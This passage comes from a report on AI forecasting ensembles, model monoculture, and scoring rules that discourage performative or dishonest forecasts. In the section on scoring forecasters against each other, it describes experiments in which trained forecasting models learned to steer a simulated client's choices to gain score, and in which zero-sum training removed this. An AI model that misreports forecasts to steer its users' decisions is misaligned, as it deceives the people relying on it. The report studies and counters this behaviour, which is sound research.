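Combining the best bots helped a little. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, about three points below the ten-bot team, and teams of two to ten all scored about the same. Metaculus picked the members using questions that the professionals did not answer, which avoids the main weakness of Mantic's study. But the team's 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger than three points. Better bots made a much bigger difference than combining, since the ten-bot team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

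### Search tools and scaffolding

Bots that use the same model can still search for different evidence and process it differently. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search tools, and their scores were too close to rank. The comparison was not very sensitive, because even the scores for the second-best tool, AskNews, and for no research were not clearly different.

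Similar scores also do not imply similar errors. A model using two different search tools could find different articles and make equally accurate forecasts with largely unrelated errors. Averaging those forecasts would be very useful, even though neither tool was better. Metaculus could check for this by calculating the correlations between the eleven bots' errors.

Scaffolding now clearly affects accuracy. Metaculus's best simple bot, which searches for news and then runs a single prompt, came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. It is harder to tell whether scaffolding also makes errors less alike. The ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. The leading bots therefore differed mainly in their scaffolding and research. The three points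 gained by combining them are weak evidence that these differences helped.

*What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey covering 48 bots from the spring tournament, found a correlation of 0.26 between using a GPT-5 model and a bot's score. This may be noise, since none of the survey's findings remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the correlation is real, each bot maker would do better with the popular model, which gives them a reason to make their bots more alike even though the group would gain most from someone who used a different model.

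### Samples, roles, models and training

Researchers have measured the remedies for similarity on different tasks and scales, so the results below can show whether each remedy helped but not exactly how the remedies rank.

| Source of difference | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of one system | Brier score improved from 0.118 to 0.114 |
| Higher temperature | Begin and colleagues varied it among ten traders | ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.45, accuracy from 70.4% to 66.0% |
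| Assigned roles | Begin and colleagues gave ten traders different roles | ρ fell to 0.44, accuracy was 73.2% |
| Different base models | Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy | Error was 6.6% lower than with separate teams of each model |
| Different training | Aitchison and colleagues added a specially trained model to GPT-5 and Gemini | Score rose by about 2.7 points |
| Different information | Tiwari and colleagues hid existing forecasts from the models | The models' contribution roughly doubled |
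| Human members | Tiwari and colleagues added outside forecasts, many of them human, to a mix of four models | Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.073 |

Combining more samples from a model removes only the randomness in its answers. Raising the temperature adds more of that randomness, which lowers the correlation between its answers just as adding noise to a copy lowers its correlation with the original.

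Roles are more promising in principle, because a model told to be a skeptic might look for evidence that it would otherwise ignore. But the gain in the table may be due to chance. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* collects comments from 37 bot makers after the spring tournament, and a common theme was that extra roles and clever structures do harm, though many of the bot makers could not test their advice properly. Metaculus has tried giving its bots different personalities in small experiments, including one with 30 questions, and saw little or no improvement.

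The case for using different base models is stronger, provided the models are about equally accurate. However, the mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested did not significantly beat copies of the most accurate model. Someone who already uses the best model should therefore look for a second that is nearly as accurate, or give a weaker one less weight.

Adding a differently trained model may improve a group's accuracy more than adding another of the usual kind. In Mantic's data, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, compared with 2.7 points when the mixture also included a specially trained model. The best three-way mixture gave that model 56% of the weight. Because it had been trained on forecasting questions, some of the 2.7 points may reflect its accuracy rather than its difference from the others. Testing a second model with equally good but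 unrelated training would help separate the two effects.

### Different information

Giving each model different information has the best theoretical case of the remedies that use only AI, because it can correct an error that every model would otherwise make. Even identical models could make largely independent errors if each read different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers testing AI groups report how much evidence the members share, as well as which models are in the group.

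A forecaster that sees only a tenth of the available articles will usually be less accurate than one that sees them all, so a client who buys a single forecast should want it to use all of them. A group that divides the articles among its members has to make up for the lost accuracy by combining what they found. If ten forecasters each see a different article, a plain average of their probabilities can be too cautious, as in the earlier example of five systems that found independent evidence about a bank.

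Direct evidence is scarce. Schneider and Schramm gave group members different background notes, but the notes contained little that improved forecasts. The clearest result is from Tiwari and colleagues, shown in the table. Keeping forecasters from seeing each other's answers has no drawback if someone combines the forecasts afterwards, and it can be done with any model.

### Crowds of people and AI

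People draw on conversations, local knowledge and professional experience that a model may never read about. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, who compared groups of 2 to 16 people, language models or both. The models were individually more accurate but less varied than the people, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models.

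Data from Tiwari and colleagues allow a rough comparison between adding models and adding people. Their best single model had a Brier score of 0.095, and the best mix of four models scored 0.087, 8% lower. Adding forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods lowered the score by a further 16%. The four models were fairly weak and could not search for news, so the 16% figure probably overstates how much the outside forecasts would improve a good AI forecaster today.

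Tiwari and colleagues added the models to market and crowd forecasts. The models received a combined weight of 20% in the quarter with the fewest participants and 3% in the quarter with the most. On 1,173 later questions, adding them improved the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the earlier gain of 0.0025, but the 95% interval narrowly included zero.

FutureEval is a better test because its bots are much stronger. The professionals and the ten best bots scored almost the same in summer, and when two forecasters are equally accurate, their plain average beats both at any correlation below 1. A fifty-fifty average of the two teams' probabilities would have scored at least −0.13, the midpoint of their scores, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If the teams disagreed substantially, the average would have beaten both. Metaculus already has the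 forecasts needed to calculate the average's score.

How people and AI combine their forecasts also matters. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own, the models' accuracy improved by 17–28%. A simple average of the human and AI forecasts was more accurate than the revised forecasts.

In practice, people more often consult an AI before they forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered experiment in which this made people more accurate, even when the AI was instructed to be overconfident. But help that improves every individual forecast can make the crowd's average worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people each miss by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average then misses by 5.3 points. If they all consult the same AI, each might miss by only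 8 points, but with a correlation of 0.6, and their average would miss by 6.4. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) also warns that careless use of AI advice can undo the benefits of human diversity.

The effect probably depends on who is using the AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams without AI to 14 teams that each had one of four models. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others worked through the question with it. The paper concludes that people's own abilities predicted accuracy and that their model's benchmark scores did not. But with only three or four teams per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between models.

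A crowd can keep most of the benefit of both human and AI forecasts if people write down their own forecast before they see the AI's and a program combines the two. But anyone paid for individual accuracy has good reason to look at the AI's forecast first.

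## Scoring and coordination rules that change forecasters' incentives

A forecaster rewarded for individual accuracy has reason to copy a good forecast. If people act on its forecasts, it also has reason to use them to steer the outcome. Clients, contest organizers and regulators can change these incentives by changing how they score forecasts and when they let forecasters see one another's answers.

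### Why proper scores favor predictable outcomes

If a forecaster publishes a probability q for an event whose actual chance is p, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The proof that honesty minimizes this loss assumes that publishing q doesn't change p. If it does, the forecaster can lower its expected loss by publishing a less accurate forecast that makes the event more predictable. This is why a false 0% had a better expected score than an accurate 10% in the earlier bank example.

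Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which a different forecast scores better. If the outcome depends on the forecast through a randomly chosen smooth function, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

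Under the Brier score, the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose each point added to the forecast raises the chance by L points. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

q − p = L(q − ½)

when the best forecast lies between 0 and 1. With L at 0.2, a forecaster who publishes 80% does so knowing that the chance is 74%. The error never exceeds L/2. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was typically about as inaccurate as a seven-point miss on a yes-or-no question.

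*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the distortion causes deaths. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. Among one type of patient, 90% die without this care and 20% die with it. The best-scoring forecast for these patients is exactly 70%. With that forecast they don't receive the extra care, so 90% die, and the forecast is off by only 20 percentage points.

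For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can nearly remove the distortion if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, L. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' rule, the penalty for a given mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the error within two percentage points when L is 0.6, the penalty for a small mistake has to be about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%, so an AI trained on this rule might forecast poorly near 50%. They proved that any rule with this accuracy has similarly uneven penalties, and that with three outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

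Another solution is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and leave that out of the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that this works if the judge sees at least two outcomes of the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes q for n similar banks, and a share s of them suffer runs. The penalty is

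(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in s, so the average penalty is exactly (q − p)². In the bank example, the accurate 10% forecast now has an expected penalty of 0, and the inaccurate 0% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0016. This rule suits travel times better than wars, because wars do not come in batches. It also does not help with the nervous depositors, because a 100% forecast that causes a run has no penalty either.

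### Forecasts that decide what the client does

A client can instead ask for conditional forecasts, in which the forecaster predicts what would happen under each available option. The client then picks one option, and only the forecast for that option is scored, because nobody learns what the others would have led to. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this arrangement gives a forecaster a new way to gain from lying.

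Suppose a regulator can try to save a bank with a merger, which would work 50% of the time, or a loan, which would work 25% of the time. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the regulator chooses the merger, and the forecaster expects a logarithmic loss of 0.693. If the forecaster reports the loan's chance honestly but falsely gives the merger only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses the loan. The loan's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.562. The false forecast can't be checked against an outcome because the merger is never tried.

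Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike makes honesty the best policy for a single forecaster advising a client who always takes the option with the best forecast.

Prediction markets have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever the market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects solar's price, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because wind's price was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the trader collects the reward for correcting its price.

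Chen and colleagues proved that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the client chooses each one with a probability above zero. The client can then divide the score by the probability of the option chosen, so that rarely chosen options count for more. Under this rule, lying about the merger would add 0.09 to the forecaster's expected Brier loss, whichever option the regulator favored. But the regulator would sometimes have to choose the worse option, and that commitment would be hard to keep while a bank is failing.

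The client could also pay the forecaster a share of the benefit from the chosen option. This removes the conflict of interest, but the client has to assign a numerical value to every outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that adding a small accuracy score also makes the forecast for the chosen option honest, if the options differ in value by at least a known amount.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

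Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters. With a proper score for which higher is better, each forecaster receives

own score − average score of the others

These results add up to zero across the group, so this is called zero-sum scoring.

The bank example shows why a zero-sum score removes the incentive to steer the outcome. Suppose depositors read the average of two forecasts, and the chance of a run is again 4% plus 0.6 times that average. If both forecasters publish 10%, they are accurate and each expects a Brier loss of 0.090. If one publishes 0% instead, the chance of a run falls to 7% and that forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.070, so an ordinary Brier score rewards the false forecast. But the lower chance of a run also reduces the rival's expected loss, to 0.066. The zero-sum score is the rival's loss minus the forecaster's own, so the false forecast earns −0.004, compared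 with 0 when both publish 10%. The event's unpredictability, p(1 − p), adds the same amount to both losses and cancels out.

Hudson's main theorem applies this idea to conditional forecasts. The client judges each option by the most favorable forecast anyone gives it, then takes the option that looks best. If there are two or more forecasters and all know the true probabilities, honest forecasting is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the client chooses the truly best option and all the forecasters report honestly on that option.

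Suppose both forecasters tell the regulator that the merger has a 20% chance, so the regulator chooses the loan and both score zero. If one switched to the honest 50%, the regulator would choose the merger. The honest forecaster would then gain 0.223 on average on the logarithmic score, and its rival would lose the same amount. Because either forecaster would gain by switching, the shared lie is unstable. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result.

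In small experiments, Hudson trained models to forecast in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated client used the forecasts to choose actions, and training could exploit a forecast's effect on that choice. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions the client took but less accurate about actions in general, and the client's benefit soon stopped rising. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the client's benefit kept rising. Zero-sum training also helped models that had already learned to steer the client. The version that pitted two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other eliminated this steering faster than training in a world where steering was impossible.

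### Identical forecasters, collusion and private information

Forecasters that publish identical forecasts always get a zero-sum score of zero, however wrong they are. Suppose the five AI systems in the bank example all publish 20% when the real chance is 16%. The ordinary Brier score adds 0.0016 to each system's loss for the error, but their zero-sum scores are still zero. A client who saw only the zero-sum scores could not tell this group from one that all published 16%.

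When forecasters share a mistake, relative scores still reward the first one to correct it. In one of Hudson's experiments, a model trained successfully against an exact copy of itself. Its score was always zero, but the training method could still calculate how a small change would make it better than the copy. In a live contest, a forecaster would need different evidence or a better model to find the correction, and a monoculture lacks both.

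Hudson's preprint *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also considers forecasters who cooperate. If the client averages the forecasts, one honest forecaster in a large group may be unable to change the decision. But if one forecaster misleads the client, the others can jointly correct the decision and profit from it. Cooperation helps the client in this case, but it would be harmful if one company controlled all the forecasters and also traded the bank's shares. The company could have them all publish the same lie without losing anything on the scores, which would still sum to zero.

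Hudson leaves private information to future work, but it can bring back the incentive to steer. A forecaster can gain by steering the decision toward events that its rival misjudges, rather than toward predictable ones. Suppose both forecasters know that the merger would work 50% of the time, but only one knows that the loan would work 40% of the time. The other believes 25%. If the better-informed forecaster announces 51% for the loan, the regulator chooses it. That forecast is 11 points from the true probability and the rival's is 15 points away, so the better-informed forecaster gains 0.0104 on the Brier score. If it had been honest, the regulator would have chosen the merger, and it would have gained nothing because the two forecasters agree about the merger.

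Spreading influence among many forecasters gives some protection against misstated forecasts, even with ordinary scores. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a market's forecasts come close to correct ones when each trader has little weight. If 20 forecasters equally share an influence of 0.6, each has 0.03, so by the formula above none gains by misstating the chance by more than 1.5 percentage points. But if one company ran 20 copies of a forecaster to maximize their combined score, the copies would together act with an influence of 0.6 again.

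### Sealed forecasts

The simplest rule against copying is to make forecasters commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. They can then exchange forecasts and reasons and answer again, and the client keeps both sets of answers. In the earlier bank example, this rule would have stopped the copying, but three of the systems would still have shared their base model's mistake.

Researchers have tested the two stages separately. Tiwari and colleagues' results support the sealed round, and Schneider and Schramm's suggest that exchange is worthwhile mainly in groups that combine different models.

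Metaculus already uses a version of the sealed round. According to its *Scores FAQ*, many tournament questions start with a period when the site hides the crowd's forecast, because copying it would earn decent scores. Hiding the forecast doesn't stop entrants from consulting the same AI model.

### Pay for improving on the crowd

The Peer score that Metaculus uses is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. It has the same form as Hudson's rule, but it still rewards copying. For example, if one forecaster gives an event 60%, another gives it 80%, and a third copies their average of 70%, the copier's Peer score is +1 if the event happens and +6 if it does not. The copier gains from averaging, whereas it would earn nothing in Hanson's market.

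Numerai, a hedge fund that buys stock forecasts from outside data scientists, pays directly for originality. It combines the submissions into a "Meta Model", giving more weight to people who stake more money on their forecasts. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains how it measures what each submission adds. The fund removes the part of the submission that the Meta Model already contains and checks whether the remainder predicts returns. With forecasts and returns on a standard scale, this comes to

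contribution = own correlation with returns − similarity to Meta Model × Meta Model's correlation with returns

For rounds from November 6, 2026, Numerai's *Scoring* sets the main tournament payout at 8 times a submission's correlation plus 32 times its contribution, after removing certain common factors from both. The invented figures below show the effect when the Meta Model's correlation with returns is 0.030.

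| Submission | Correlation with returns | Similarity to Meta Model | Contribution | Payout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of Meta Model | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Slightly worse near-copy | 0.025 | 0.9 | −0.002 | 0.14 |
| Weaker but different | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.41 |

The different submission earns the most even though it is only half as accurate as the copy, which is right for a buyer who will combine them. The copy still earns something because part of the payout rewards accuracy alone. Such formulas are hard to get right. When Numerai introduced an earlier measure in *True Contribution Details*, it explained that without the measure, users could earn large payouts while contributing little information to its portfolio. The current formula took effect for all entrants in the same round, so an improvement in the Meta Model would not prove that the formula caused it.

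In Morris and Shin's model, rewarding forecasters for differing from one another makes individual forecasters less accurate, so it does not suit a client who needs only one good forecast.

### Removing shared information afterwards

A client can also correct for shared information when combining the forecasts, without changing the incentives. In 2019 Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed asking each person for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction shows whether shared information is moving the group's average estimate up or down.

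For example, suppose the true value is 100 and everyone has read a report with an estimate of 140. Each person also has private evidence, which averages 100 across the group, and gives it the same weight as the report, so their estimates average 120. When they predict one another's estimates, they lean further toward the report because they know everyone has read it, and these predictions average 130. The simplest version of the method moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the gap between them, to 110. Moving it twice as far would give 100, but the client would have to know how much weight people gave the report.

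The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, applies similar reasoning to questions with fixed answers. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" then gets 40% of the answers instead of the expected 25%, so the method correctly chooses it. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others often get it wrong, so they predict many wrong answers. Prelec and colleagues proved that the method finds the right answer under idealised conditions, and it beat majority voting in their experiments with people.

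Both methods need some members to have information that the others lack. Ten copies of a model with the same misconception would all give the wrong answer and predict that the others would agree, so neither method would detect the error. Both methods also rely on forecasters to predict one another well, and language models have struggled to infer how others reason from those others' past choices.

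### Contests with one prize

Many forecasting contests give most of the reward to the winner, which encourages exaggeration even if the scores are proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, so its estimated chance of winning rises to 80%.

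The winner of a 2017 basketball contest on the data science site Kaggle told an interviewer that they had built their entry by modelling their competitors' forecasts as well as the games. They then looked for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They proposed a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on its score minus the others' average score. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance, and the one with the better Brier score gains half the difference between their scores. The forecaster who believes 80% then expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports 80% and 49.4% of the time if it reports 95%.

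In a lottery on one event, the better forecaster is only slightly more likely to win. With many events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues proved that the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty is the best strategy in this version only if knowing the outcome of one event wouldn't help forecasters predict the others. Metaculus instead divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, but it describes this method as essentially proper only for tournaments with many independent questions.

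However, exaggeration can make a crowd's average forecast more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a plain average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a plain average of honest ones. Forecasters who want to stand out rely more on their private evidence, as in Morris and Shin's model. Witkowski and colleagues still prefer honest forecasts, because better ways of combining them consistently beat a plain average in practice.

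### Competition among users of the same AI

In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) examines whether competition by itself would make AI users' outputs less alike. In the model, users of a single AI tool earn less when others produce the same output. They can make the tool's answers more or less varied but cannot change how the tool ranks them.

Suppose two AI traders each have time to investigate one of two mispriced contracts. Correcting the first is worth $3 and correcting the second $2, and if both traders pick the same contract they split the money. In equilibrium, each investigates the first contract 80% of the time. Together they would earn more by doing so 60% of the time:

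| Chance of picking the $3 contract | Expected total earnings |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.00 |
| 80% (equilibrium) | $3.60 |
| 60% (best for the group) | $3.80 |

Raghavan proved that having more competitors, or a larger penalty for matching, makes users' choices more varied, but still less varied than would be best for everyone. Experiments in which language models played Scattergories, a word game that rewards valid answers nobody else gives, broadly matched these predictions. The best model depended on how strong the competition was, and weaker models could still win some market share.

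This suggests that a monoculture of forecasters is less likely to last where similarity costs them money. It does in prediction markets, because the first trader to correct a price leaves less profit for the next, but not on ordinary leaderboards.

### Slower and staggered updates

The earlier calculations showed that smaller updates can stop six navigation apps from overreacting to the same traffic data, which none of the rules against copying does. Numerai's payout rules encourage smaller changes through a planned reduction in payouts, from November 14, 2026, for models whose forecasts change a lot between submissions. The aim may be to limit trading costs, but a similar rule could discourage overreaction elsewhere.

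Apps can also take turns updating, so that later apps see the effect of earlier corrections before making their own. Suppose only one of the six apps, whose total influence is 1.2, adopts the latest travel time after each trip. If all the forecasts start one minute too high, trips stay within five seconds of the correct 30 minutes once every app has updated twice. In this equation, taking turns works for any number of equally influential apps as long as each one's influence is below 1.

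When total influence exceeds 1, staggering updates, like making them smaller, can delay a bank run but not prevent it, though the delay would give a regulator time to act. Staggering could also help when a vendor replaces a model that many forecasters use. If the forecasters switched one at a time, the vendor could measure the effect of the first switch before continuing. This is only a proposal, and it would require competing companies to coordinate their updates.

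### Random mixtures and conditional forecasts

Randomising among models has a stronger theoretical basis, because Farina and Perdomo proved that no-regret learning leads to a nearly stable mixture even when the outcome responds abruptly. Randomness also prevents everyone from reacting in the same way. In the earlier example with 18 cars, the app could send each driver to the side road with a probability of one third, so that six would go on average and both roads would take about 30 minutes. However, a stable mixture can still forecast badly, and a company might find it hard to sell forecasts or advice chosen partly at random.

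Conditional forecasts can solve the problem of self-defeating forecasts. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives a large COVID-19 outbreak more than a 50% chance. If distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise always happen, no unconditional forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. This is not guaranteed if the forecast might also affect the outcome in other ways.

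This condition is hard to meet for a bank run. A forecaster could give one probability of a run if the government guarantees deposits and another if it does not, but depositors would still read both numbers and might withdraw their money in response. Making the forecast conditional on what depositors do would remove that influence, but it would leave almost nothing to predict, because a run consists of depositors withdrawing their money.
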